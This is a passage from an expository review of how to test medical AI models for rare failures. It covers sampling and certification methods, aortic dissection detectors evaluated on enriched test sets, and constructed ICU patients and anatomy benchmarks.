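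Average scores can also hide this instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue images. Rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on average accuracy, so the improvements must have roughly offset the new errors. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites a study that reworded each general question ten ways and found that performance varied by up to 45% between equivalent wordings.

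Researchers disagree about which measure matters more. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) objects that worst-case tests ignore how likely a harmful input is in the real world. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adds that hardly any classifier could withstand every perturbation of every input. Both propose measuring the probability of failure under random perturbations instead. But that probability depends on which perturbations the tester assumes, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) notes. If a tester drew equally from 50 reassuring remarks and the model failed on only one, "he always gets like this", the measured failure rate would be 2%. If that remark appeared in a quarter of a hospital's records, the failure rate there would be 25%.

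An emergency department has reason to measure both the average rate and the worst case. The average rate under realistic perturbations predicts how many patients the model will miss. A worst-case search can find a weakness, such as sensitivity to that one remark, which developers may then be able to fix.

### When a search finds nothing

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare failures. *RoMA* (2021) describes misleading versions of an image as typically too sparse to estimate their frequency by plain sampling. If one variant in a million caused a miss, a tester would need about three million random variants for a 95% chance of finding one. A search that adapts to the model's answers could find one much sooner.

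A search that finds no failure may have been too weak, like the single-step attack in Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray audit. If an adaptive search tries 100 variants, they are not 100 independent trials, because each attempt depends on the earlier answers. Kaur counts the whole search as one trial and asks how often it would find a failure in a weak model and in an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search finds a failure in 90% of weak models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If it would also find a failure in 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5 (0.15 ÷ 0.1).

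Testers can estimate the first rate by running the search on models with a known weakness. For example, they could train a triage model to overlook dissections whenever a relative mentions anxiety, then check how often the search finds that weakness. A few such models would give only a rough estimate, and a search that finds planted weaknesses may still miss ones that arise naturally.

A certified bound is stronger evidence, because it uses mathematics to cover perturbations that nobody has tried. Some methods analyse the network and prove that no change within a specified range can alter its answer. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that the answer will stay the same for any change below a certain size. The size of the majority is estimated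 from samples, so this guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

The guarantee covers only the perturbations in the definition. *PRoA* (Zhang et al., 2022) notes that statistical methods mostly deal with small changes added to individual pixels and need assumptions about the network or its inputs. Its own method treats the network as a black box and bounds the probability of failure under broader image transformations. *PROVEN* (2018) also certifies a probability instead of the worst case, and suggests this is more informative when the noise distribution is known. These certificates apply to image changes, so none would cover a relative's remark in a triage note.

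A certificate also applies to one case at a time and guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a model's wrong answer for a patient with a dissection could be certified. Even if the model gave correct, certified answers for all seven Boston dissections, the upper limit on its miss rate for new patients would still be 35%.

### Learning more from few cases

Testers can get more out of a limited number of cases, but each method replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

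In stratified sampling, the tester divides patients into groups, tests a chosen number from each, and weights the results by each group's natural share. A random sample of 60 dissections would include only three or four painless ones. A stratified sample of the same size could include 30, and a perfect score on those would put an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate for painless dissections. But the sample would then include fewer painful dissections, and the overall estimate would depend on knowing each group's share. If a model misses 2% of painful dissections and 40% of painless ones, its overall miss rate is 4.3% when 6% of dissections are painless, but 6.6% when 12% are. The true share of painless dissections could well be higher than the recorded share, because they are easy to miss.

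Importance sampling also tests the dangerous cases more often than they occur. The tester draws each case x from a new distribution q instead of the natural distribution p, and then corrects for the difference:

estimated miss rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ miss(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

The term miss(x) is 1 if the model misses the case and 0 otherwise. Suppose a misleading remark appears in 1% of records, and the tester puts it in half of the test cases. A miss with the remark has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and a miss without it has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If the remark causes most misses, the tester sees many more of them and gets a more precise estimate. But one miss without the remark changes the result as much as 99 misses with it.

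The method therefore assumes that the tester knows roughly where the failures are. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the new distribution gives too little probability to some failures, their weights can become extremely large and ruin the estimate. The estimate can also be falsely reassuring if the sample contains none of those failures.

Researchers have mainly tried such methods on rare outputs of language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for most of the harmful prompts tested, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, periodically shifting effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure, so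 they don't have to design a new distribution. Their method assumes that the model's internal signals can identify those answers early.

To estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks each event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The paper also found that importance sampling over possible inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. Methods like these could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often a chatbot tells one particular patient to stay at home, but they don't add new patient cases to the test.

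Pooling cases across hospitals adds new patients, but simply adding up the cases assumes that the model's sensitivity is the same at every hospital. *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies* explains that a test's accuracy often differs between studies by more than chance. If ten hospitals each contributed ten dissections and the correlation within hospitals were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 100 cases would provide about as much information as 53 independent cases.

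A random-effects model allows sensitivity to vary from place to place. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation of Periapical Lesions* used one to combine seven studies of programs that look for damage around the roots of teeth. The pooled sensitivity was 88.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.6% to 94.2%. If the 1,214 positive cases had been independent and equally difficult, the margin would have been less than two percentage points either way. The reported variation between studies implies that sensitivity in a new setting could range from about 50% to 98%. Random-effects models still assume that the studies are independent. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning models for colorectal cancer detection* cautions that groups of patients from the same development program may not be independent, which would make the confidence interval too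 narrow.

Pooling can also change the mix of patients. In Wundram and colleagues' Berlin data, the Charité university hospitals had 12.46 type A dissections per 100,000 emergency patients, compared with 2.96 at hospitals outside the two largest groups. The Charité treated 13% of the city's emergency patients but 30% of these dissections. A pooled test set would therefore represent university hospitals better than the smaller ones, where staff see dissections less often.

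In Bayesian borrowing, the tester uses results from a related condition to form a probability distribution for the miss rate, called a prior, and updates it with the new cases. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. An older agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with that average and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%. With this prior, the upper limit fell to 0.11%.

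They argue that people should use their prior knowledge and report the full range of uncertainty instead of a single cautious limit. Ignoring prior knowledge doesn't make the answer objective. With only ten cases and no failures, priors that statisticians regard as neutral can give upper limits on the failure rate anywhere from nearly zero to 23.8%.

For rare emergencies, though, borrowing can supply almost all of the apparent evidence. If a tester counts a model's results on pulmonary embolism as 50 dissections with one miss, seven real dissections without a miss lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 5.2%, compared with 35% without borrowing. That is almost as good as 59 real dissections without a miss, provided that the model handles the two diseases equally well. Heart attacks would be a worse source to borrow from, since a model that is good at ruling them out may, like those in Boston,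 stop there and miss the dissection.

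## Aortic dissection detectors and enriched test sets

Testers can search hospital archives for patients with a confirmed dissection and combine them with a chosen number of patients without one, instead of waiting for 720,000 emergency visits to produce 59 dissections. In the resulting enriched test set, dissection is much more common than in the emergency department. Developers of software that looks for dissections on CT scans routinely test it this way, so their studies show the benefits and limits of enrichment.

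Most of these programs read CT angiograms, which are scans taken after staff inject a dye that makes the blood in the aorta look bright. A dissection usually appears as a thin flap between the true channel and the false one. If the program finds signs of a dissection, it alerts a radiologist, who might otherwise reach that scan much later.

### Tests with enough dissections

In *Multi-Stage Cascaded Deep Learning-Based Model for Acute Aortic Syndrome Detection*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 1,015 scans from Taiwan and tested it on 260 scans from 14 American sites. Of the 260 patients, 100 had an acute aortic syndrome. The program's sensitivity for dissection was 96% (95% confidence interval 89% to 99%). Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition for whom it raised no alert, was 93%.

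Norajitra, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025), in *Automated AI detection of thoracic aortic dissection on CT imaging*, trained a network on 157 patients from a hospital in Mannheim, Germany. They tested it on 106 other patients from the same hospital and on 138 from public collections. Laletin, Ayobi and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning-Powered Application for Aortic Dissection Triage Prioritization*, tested a commercial program, CINA-CHEST, on 1,303 scans from more than 200 American and European cities. Some of these researchers work for Avicenna.AI, the company that makes CINA-CHEST.

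Companies seeking approval to sell such software use test sets of a similar size. Aidoc tested a new version of its BriefCase-Triage program on 509 scans from five American sites, according to clearance documents from the FDA (2025), the American regulator of medical devices. Innolitics, which runs an online database of clearances, lists 499 scans for an earlier version. Laletin and colleagues report that 192 of those scans showed a dissection.

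| Test | Positive scans | Control scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, all acute aortic syndromes | 100 | 160 | 94% | 93% |
| Norajitra and colleagues, same hospital | 38 | 68 | 97.4% | 100% |
| Norajitra and colleagues, public collections | 100 | 38 | 92.0% | 100% |
| Laletin and colleagues | 137 | 1,166 | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| BriefCase-Triage, 2025 version | 205 | 304 | 92.7% | 92.8% |

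Enrichment solves the problem of too few cases. At the American rate, Aidoc would have needed about 2.5 million emergency visits to collect 205 dissections without it. CINA-CHEST detected all 63 type A dissections in its test, enough to support a sensitivity above 95% for the type that usually needs surgery. It missed eight of the 74 type B dissections.

A large test can still have a low pass mark. Aidoc's goal was a confidence interval entirely above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. At its default setting, BriefCase-Triage missed 15 of the 205 dissections. At one of four alternative settings, which produces fewer false alarms, it missed 28 dissections and still met the goal.

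### Which patients enter the test

The people who build an enriched test set choose both the dissections and the controls, and either choice can make the test easier or harder than real practice, which is called a spectrum effect. All 20 diagnostic studies in a review by Zhao and colleagues chose patients this way. The reviewers still rated the risk of bias from patient selection as low, reasoning that a machine applies the same rules to every scan. That argument applies to bias in reading the scans, but a machine's score can still be too high if the test leaves out the hard patients. Only five of the 40 sets of results in the review came from tests on independent data (external validation).

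Norajitra and colleagues show how much a network's measured sensitivity can depend on which dissections are tested. They put 16 dissections with atypical anatomy, such as a subtle membrane with no visible false channel, into a separate test set. The network found 13 of these (81%), compared with 37 of the 38 dissections (97%) in the main test. They collected 124 dissections from the hospital in total. Weighting the two results by the shares of atypical and other cases in that total gives a sensitivity of 95.3%, two points below the main result.

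The network missed three of the 16 atypical dissections and one in the other group, so the difference could be chance, and 13 out of 16 supports only a sensitivity above 58%. But the errors make medical sense, because two of the missed scans showed no membrane, only indirect signs such as blood in the aortic wall or around the heart. Norajitra and colleagues also report weaker results on very short membranes and on images processed only for viewing the lungs. Two radiology residents found only nine and eight of the 16 atypical cases, so the network may be most useful on these cases, even though it scores lower on them.

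All 100 dissections in the public collections used for external testing were type B and came from one hospital in China, so the test did not measure detection of type A at other hospitals. Type B may be harder for software to detect, since Zhao and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 83% for type B and 95% for type A.

The 38 controls came from a different collection. A network can sometimes tell two collections apart by their scanners instead of by the disease, but that is less likely here because this network has to outline the dissection itself. Having no false alarms in 38 controls supports only a specificity above 92%. *Streamlining Acute Abdominal Aortic Dissection Management* tested a similar program for dissections in the abdomen. The program found all 100 dissections in its external test but raised false alarms on 147 of 1,089 controls, or 13.5%.

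Disputed cases can also have a large effect on test results. The radiologists who set the correct answers had disagreed about six of the eight dissections that CINA-CHEST missed. If Laletin and colleagues had kept only scans on which everyone agreed, most of the misses would have been excluded. They also counted chronic dissections as positive, although finding a tear that a patient has had for months is a different task from finding a new one.

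A detector's measured accuracy depends on the controls as much as on the cases. Eggleton and colleagues describe a program that looks for aortic dissection on an ECG. Against matched controls, it had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 94.6%. In a chest-pain cohort, which is closer to the patients an emergency doctor has to sort, sensitivity was 83.9% and specificity was 90.3%.

### Related conditions, poor scans and perturbations

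The other two acute aortic syndromes are intramural haematoma, in which blood collects inside the aortic wall without an obvious flap, and penetrating ulcer, in which a diseased patch of the inner lining erodes into the wall. Both can be emergencies and are harder to see than a typical dissection. Chang and colleagues' program had a sensitivity of 92% for haematomas and 83% for ulcers. The confidence interval for ulcers runs from 59% to 94%, which suggests the test included only about 18 of them.

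A program tested only for dissection can score higher by missing other aortic emergencies. Laletin and colleagues counted an alert on a haematoma without a dissection as a false alarm, and no alert as correct. Seven of CINA-CHEST's 32 false alarms were on ulcers, haematomas or aneurysms (bulges in the aorta) that looked like dissections. A radiologist who opened some of those scans early would have found another emergency. If the developers trained the program not to flag these conditions, its specificity would improve.

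Some test sets also leave out poor-quality scans. Chang and colleagues excluded scans with severe metal or motion artefacts, and Aidoc's earlier test excluded scans with severe metal artefacts. Such artefacts come from implants and from patients who can't lie still, who may well include patients in severe pain. For the 2025 test, Aidoc excluded only scans that didn't show enough of the body. Sensitivity hardly changed between Aidoc's two tests (93.2% and 92.7%), which is mildly reassuring, although both the program and the patients were different.

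Errors tended to involve imperfect scans when researchers kept them in the test set. Poor contrast accounted for 13 of CINA-CHEST's 32 false alarms and motion for another ten. Among the eight scans with missed dissections, one was noisy, one had streaks, one had motion artefacts and one had poor contrast. Another stopped at the right kidney and showed the dissection only in its last two slices.

American rules for this type of software, reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2025), require enough test cases from important subgroups, including patients with associated diseases and scans made in different ways. Aidoc's public summary counts scans by sex and scanner manufacturer, but it doesn't report sensitivity for any of these groups or separate type A from type B dissections. The FDA may have seen more detail, but hospitals that rely on the public summary can't check how well the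 program works for the patients they worry about.

None of the studies cited here reports a test on perturbed versions of the same scans. Their analyses of scan quality are a weak substitute because they compare different patients. For example, Chang and colleagues found a sensitivity of 95% on scans with slices up to 2 mm thick and 90% on thicker ones. The confidence intervals overlap, and the patients with thicker slices may have had subtler disease. Researchers could test the effect of slice thickness by reconstructing the same scans at both thicknesses. They could also add noise or reduce the contrast, then count how many dissections the program no longer detects.

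### How many alerts are true

An enriched test set also makes alerts look more trustworthy than they are, because precision (doctors call it positive predictive value) falls as the disease becomes rarer:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies Chang and colleagues' figures for dissection, a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%, to 100,000 scans at different prevalences. In two studies cited by Eggleton and colleagues, 4.3% and 2.7% of CT scans for suspected dissection were positive.

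| Patients scanned | Prevalence | Dissections caught | Dissections missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical enriched test set | 40% | 38,400 | 1,600 | 4,200 | 90% |
| Suspected dissection, first study | 4.3% | 4,128 | 172 | 6,699 | 38% |
| Suspected dissection, second study | 2.7% | 2,592 | 108 | 6,811 | 28% |
| Broader use | 1% | 960 | 40 | 6,930 | 12% |
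| Close to all patients with chest pain | 0.1% | 96 | 4 | 6,993 | 1.4% |

Published figures for precision are therefore hard to compare. Laletin and colleagues report a precision of 80.1% for CINA-CHEST on a test set in which 10.5% of patients had a dissection. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be about 26%. Zhao and colleagues calculate a precision of 83% for the average program by assuming that 30% of patients have a dissection. At one in 980, the rate among patients with chest pain and no injury, the average program's precision would be 1.1%.

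Aidoc's summary is more realistic. About 190 of the 212 alerts in its test set (90%) were correct, but the company reports a precision of 24.7%, which corresponds to a prevalence of about 2.5%. At that prevalence, 10,000 scans would include 250 dissections. The default setting would miss 18 of them and raise about 700 false alarms. The most sensitive setting would miss 11 and raise 1,150 false alarms, and the least sensitive would miss 34 and raise 220.

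Whether 1,150 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. BriefCase-Triage only notifies staff and never moves a scan down the queue, so a false alarm mainly interrupts a radiologist for a few minutes. Finding seven more dissections is well worth those interruptions. A false alarm does more harm if it leads to another scan with an injection of dye, and radiologists who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones.

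### Results in consecutive patients

The best way to check an enriched test's results is to run the same program on everyone who arrives. *A Deep Learning System for Rapid and Accurate Warning* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of test for iAorta, a program that looks for all acute aortic syndromes on CT scans without dye. In China, such scans cost about a fifth as much as CT angiograms, and more than half of patients with acute chest pain get one first because doctors suspect something less serious.

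The program had to detect damage that is nearly invisible without dye. Hu and colleagues trained it on 3,350 examinations that each included a scan with dye and a scan without. Radiologists marked the damage on the scan with dye, and software transferred the marks to the scan without it.

The researchers first tested iAorta on 20,750 scans from eight hospitals, again from patients who had both kinds of scan. They then ran it on past scans from 137,525 consecutive patients with acute chest pain at three hospitals.

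| | Patients who also had a CT angiogram | Consecutive patients with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4–98.4% | 91.3–94.2% |
| Specificity | 92.9–94.7% | 99.1–99.3% |

In consecutive patients, the program missed more emergencies but raised far fewer false alarms, probably because the patients were different. Chinese doctors reserve CT angiograms for people at higher risk, so many controls in the first test probably had diseased aortas that were easy to confuse with a dissection. Most people with chest pain have a normal aorta, which could explain the drop in false alarms. If patients with an obvious dissection go straight to a CT angiogram, the dissections in patients who get a cheaper scan first will tend to be harder to recognise, which could explain the additional missed emergencies. The more varied scanning protocols in the second test could also have contributed.

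This means the precision in the bottom row of the table may be too low. With a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 99.2%, about 10% of alerts would be true at a prevalence of 0.1%, rather than 1.4%. It also means the sensitivity measured on an enriched test set may be too high, which is the more dangerous error.

Hu and colleagues then used iAorta in live care for 15,584 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain who had a scan without dye. It identified 21 of the 22 who had an acute aortic syndrome. By the method used for perfect scores, this result supports a sensitivity above 80%, so even a trial of this size can't distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from one of 85%. If the specificity was the same as on the past scans, there were between 109 and 140 false alarms, and about one alert in seven was true. There may also have been more than 22 cases, because a patient whom both the program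 and the staff missed would be counted only if somebody made the diagnosis later.

The system could help patients most by speeding up diagnosis. In a separate prospective study of 13,846 patients, Hu and colleagues found that iAorta could cut the average time to the right diagnostic path from 220 minutes to 62 minutes for patients whom doctors had first suspected of having something else. The developers, several of whom work for the technology company Alibaba, ran these trials themselves, so a trial by an independent group would be valuable.

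A hospital also can't assume that staff will act on every correct alert. Hu and colleagues asked 11 radiologists to read scans from the enriched test, first alone and then with the program's results. The general radiologists' sensitivity rose from 77.8% to 89.9%, but the program alone had reached 98.4%, so they must have overruled it on some patients who had the disease. They saw its estimated probability and an explanatory map for each patient, but didn't know in advance how accurate it was. In an emergency department, where most alerts are false, radiologists might overrule it more often.

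### Patients who never reach the scanner

A CT program can only find a dissection in someone who has a CT scan. In southern Sweden, 16 of 98 patients with an acute aortic syndrome went home or to a ward without a scan that could have shown it. If a program with Chang and colleagues' overall sensitivity of 94% had read the scans of the other 82, it would have flagged about 77 patients, or 79% of the total. It would not have helped the 16 whom the staff missed, and those patients would not appear in a test set made from emergency scans of the aorta.

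Some patients with an unsuspected dissection do get a scan for another reason. The Mannheim hospital had complete scan requests for 96 patients with a dissection, and in 45 of those requests the doctor had not mentioned dissection. Norajitra and colleagues' network found 14 of the 15 unsuspected dissections in its test set. CT software can probably prevent the most harm for these patients, because a radiologist who is looking for a clot in the lungs may have no reason to hurry or to examine the aorta closely.

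Finding the others requires a program that works earlier, using an ECG, a chest X-ray or the patient's record. Eggleton and colleagues found seven studies of such programs, which performed much worse where dissections were as rare as in practice. In a Taiwanese study of more than 40,000 patients, an ECG program caught 75.8% of dissections, and 3.2% of its alerts were correct. An X-ray program caught 71.1%, and 1.4% of its alerts were correct.

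The ECG program had also learned to treat ST elevation, a classic sign of a heart attack, as evidence against dissection. This is sensible for most patients with chest pain, but a dissection that blocks an artery to the heart can also cause ST elevation. The program would then be less likely to recommend a scan for a patient whom doctors are already inclined to treat for a heart attack.

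## Tests that construct the missing patients

An enriched test set can include only patients whom a hospital has diagnosed and recorded. To test a model on other patients, researchers can generate artificial patients with dangerous measurements or search published case collections for real patients who look unusual.

### Generating critically ill patients

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Each model uses 17 measurements from the first 48 hours, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, to estimate the risk of death on a scale from 0 to 1. The alert threshold was 0.22 for the main neural networks. In the two public training datasets, 13.2% and 11.5% of patients died. Most vital signs lay near the middle of their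 range, so a random test set would contain few extreme readings.

The researchers built new patients from the records of five real survivors with healthy vital signs. They changed one sign at a time, going through the values found in the dataset in steps of one unit. For each value, they generated 48 hourly readings around it and left the rest of the record unchanged. They also changed two or six signs together, and tried every combination of scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, speech and movement responses. If a vital sign stayed in a range that medical references treat as critical, they labelled the patient as a death.

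For 12 more patients, the researchers used gradient ascent, which, like a PGD attack, changes a record in small steps that raise the model's error. They started from the records of three other survivors. Because these records are labeled "survived", the error grows as the predicted risk of death grows. The search therefore raises a healthy patient's predicted risk until it is close to the threshold. Nine of the 12 resulting patients had one worsening sign, and the other three had three. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 should count as high-risk.

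Pias and colleagues looked for changes that should affect a model's answer, whereas attackers look for changes that should not. They call a model's ability to react to the changes that should matter responsiveness. A model that ignores blood sugar would be perfectly robust to errors in the blood sugar reading, but useless for a patient whose blood sugar is dangerously low. Pias and colleagues warn that training a model to be less sensitive to small changes could make it less responsive, so a safety test has to include both kinds of change.

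### Which models missed which patients

Pias and colleagues compared three models in the most detail. Logistic regression adds up weighted summary statistics, such as a patient's mean and lowest blood pressure. The LSTM is a small neural network that reads the hourly values in order. The channel-wise LSTM processes each measurement separately before combining the results. The table shows the share of critically ill test patients for whom each model raised an alert.

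| Test patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign critical | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs critical | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign worsening | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs worsening | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

None of the three models raised an alert for abnormally slow breathing or low blood sugar. The LSTM also missed low blood oxygen, high temperature and abnormal diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two figures). A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, detected more of the signs but still missed slow breathing and high temperature. Some results on the coma scale made no medical sense. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.58 to a patient with a weak movement response and 0.01 to an otherwise identical patient with no movement response.

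The LSTM's results on the worsening patients mean little, because the researchers used LSTMs to generate those patients. Its eight alerts came at average risks of 0.22 or 0.23, right at the threshold, so the number of alerts mostly reflects where the search stopped.

The press reported a miss rate of 66% among generated patients. Pias and colleagues write that the models missed 66% of "the injuries", a word they otherwise use only for the coma-scale tests, and they do not show the calculation in the main text. They give an average detection rate of 36.5% for patients with steadily critical vital signs, which is a miss rate of 63.5%. The miss rate for the 12 worsening patients was 56%. These averages depend on how many patients of each kind the researchers generated, since the channel-wise LSTM did worst with one critical sign and best with several.

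Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reported that the models recognised an average of 34% of patient injuries. The university's press release, Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, went further, claiming that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals "would go unnoticed" if hospitals used current models. The tests can't support this claim, because the mix of generated patients doesn't match that of a real hospital, the researchers trained the models themselves, and an intensive-care unit has monitors and nurses to detect when a patient stops breathing.

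### Are the generated patients realistic?

Some of the constructed patients could not exist. The breathing-rate test has 101 values per starting patient, evidently from 0 to 100 breaths a minute, so it includes a patient who doesn't breathe for two days. Another test varies systolic pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries, across 350 values while diastolic pressure, the trough, stays at a healthy level. At the low end, the peak must then be lower than the trough. The coma-scale tests include a patient who converses normally but never opens their eyes or moves.

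Gradient ascent can also produce values outside the range of real patients. In an appendix to his dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies*, Pias (2025) lists three runs in which the search varied only blood oxygen, and all three ended at 0%. Those runs were not counted among the 12 test patients, but they show that the search moves toward what the model classifies as a dying patient, with no requirement that the result be medically possible.

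The labels are also less certain than they appear. Two doctors rated 18 patients, and the researchers inferred the other 177,489 labels from reference ranges. The doctors agreed closely on the three patients with falling blood pressure, with one putting the risk of death at 0.95 and the other at 0.90 for each. But for one patient with a falling temperature, one doctor put the risk at 0.90 and the other at 0.40.

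Nearly all of the test's 177,507 patients are variants of five real ones. Like rewordings of a vignette, these variants show much more about how the model treats those five people than about how it treats others.

The most convincing results depend only on whether the predicted risk rises when a patient gets worse, so they don't need exact labels. Logistic regression predicted a lower risk for every patient with six dangerously high readings than for the healthy survivor from whom the researchers had built that patient. The LSTM made the same mistake for about a third of them. A model that predicts a lower risk because of such readings has learned something false, even if no real patient has exactly those readings.

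### Should one abnormal sign raise the predicted risk?

A mortality model is trained on the outcomes of patients who received treatment. Nurses can correct low blood sugar within minutes, so a low reading may be a weak predictor of death, and a low predicted risk may be correct. In the generated patients, however, the reading stays critical for hours or days, as if treatment had failed or nobody had tried it. The training data contain hardly any such patients, so the model has little basis for a prediction.

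Whether the model should react depends on what the hospital uses it for. If the hospital wants to estimate how many patients will die, the model can reasonably ignore a sign that rarely leads to death. If staff rely on it as an alarm, it should react to slow breathing that lasts for hours. But a bedside monitor already does that with a simple rule, and Pias and colleagues suggest applying such rules before running the model. Missing patients with several critical signs is therefore the more serious fault. The doctors put the risk at 0.75 and 0.95 for a patient with a heart rate of 21, a systolic pressure of 52 and an oxygen saturation of 34%, while the LSTM estimated it at 0.08.

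The cancer tests show what happens when the labels are too strict. Pias and colleagues trained models to predict five-year survival using data from 248,751 patients with breast cancer and 205,555 with lung cancer. Their main breast cancer model raised no alerts for tumours of any size and few for high-grade tumours, whose cells grow and spread faster. When the researchers changed the tumour grade to 3 in survivors' records, the model flagged only 7.4% of those records.

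They counted the rest as misses because they had labelled every patient with a grade from 2 to 4 as likely to die. But in their dataset, only 19% of the 81,749 patients with grade 3 tumours died within five years, and 21% of the 3,002 with grade 4. The model raises an alert when predicted survival falls below 71%. Given only the grade, a perfectly accurate model would predict about 80% survival for these patients and raise no alert, so many of the misses are probably correct predictions. When the researchers set tumour size, lymph nodes and grade to dangerous values at the same time, the model flagged 90% of the patients built from survivors.

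### Attempts to fix the models

Pias and colleagues also retrained the models, either giving deaths more weight or adding artificial records made by blending those of patients who had died, but neither change helped much. Blending two patients' records can't produce a breathing rate lower than either patient's, so the new training data still lacked the extreme values.

Pias later added medical rules to the training, penalising predictions that violated them. The new models recognised 94% to 99% of patients with severely abnormal blood sugar. This is useful if the rules are right, but it is weak evidence of a broader improvement, because the same medical knowledge shaped both the training and the test. A fairer test would use a danger the rules don't cover.

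### Simulating a crowded emergency department

Researchers can also generate data by changing the hospital instead of the patient. Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2026), in *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models*, simulated an emergency department during a mass casualty incident such as an earthquake. They wanted to test models that predict at triage whether a patient will stay more than four hours.

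The simulation is built from records of 425,087 emergency stays at a Boston hospital. Simulated patients, copied from the real test set, arrive at random, wait for a bed and compete for clinicians and scanners. How long each one stays depends on the queues. Under normal conditions the median simulated stay was 5.81 hours, close to the real median of 5.85, but the simulated range included the true length of stay for only 79% of patients.

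The researchers then raised arrivals by 5% to 20%, cut the number of clinicians by the same proportions, or delayed laboratory tests by 5 to 20 minutes. The models' sensitivity fell by one to four percentage points. They missed four to seven long stays per 100 patients in normal conditions and five to 11 in the simulated incidents.

With 20% more arrivals, one model's misses doubled from about four to eight per 100 patients, but its overall accuracy rose from roughly 77% to 81%. The model already predicted a long stay for most people, and that prediction was correct more often in a crowded department.

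This approach avoids some of the problems with generated vital signs, because every patient is a copy of a real one and the correct answer comes from the simulation instead of a reference range. But that answer is only as accurate as the simulation, and Delos Reyes and colleagues had no records from a real disaster to check the simulation against. A 20% increase is mild for an earthquake, and the simulated arrivals had the same illnesses as patients on an ordinary day. The test therefore measures how a model performs under crowding but doesn't add any patients with rare conditions.

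### Collecting real atypical patients

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) instead uses real images of unusual bodies. Its benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, has 100 images of rare anatomical variants and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. The images include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and photographs. Among the variants are a sixth finger, a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys fused into one) and organs arranged in mirror image.

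The questions are deliberately easy, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. Each of the 34 questions appears with both typical and atypical images. A model that ignores the image and always gives the usual answer would do well on the typical images and fail on the atypical ones.

Mayer and colleagues tested 25 vision-language models, which read images and text together. The models' mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions. The last column gives the share of atypical images for which the answer matched typical anatomy.

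| | Typical images | Atypical images | Gave the typical answer to an atypical image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 41% |

Tested only on typical images, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have looked as good as the students, but it got three out of four atypical images wrong. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had one of the narrowest gaps between the two sets, but only because it did badly on both. A hospital therefore needs to see both scores as well as the difference.

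Depending on the model, 41% to 95% of the errors on atypical images matched the answer for typical anatomy. The models answered "five" 74% of the time for a hand with extra fingers and "two" 96% of the time for a fused kidney. GPT-5 got every image wrong for 16 of the 34 variants. The gap remained when Mayer and colleagues blurred all the images, lowered their contrast and added noise, so differences in image quality probably don't explain it.

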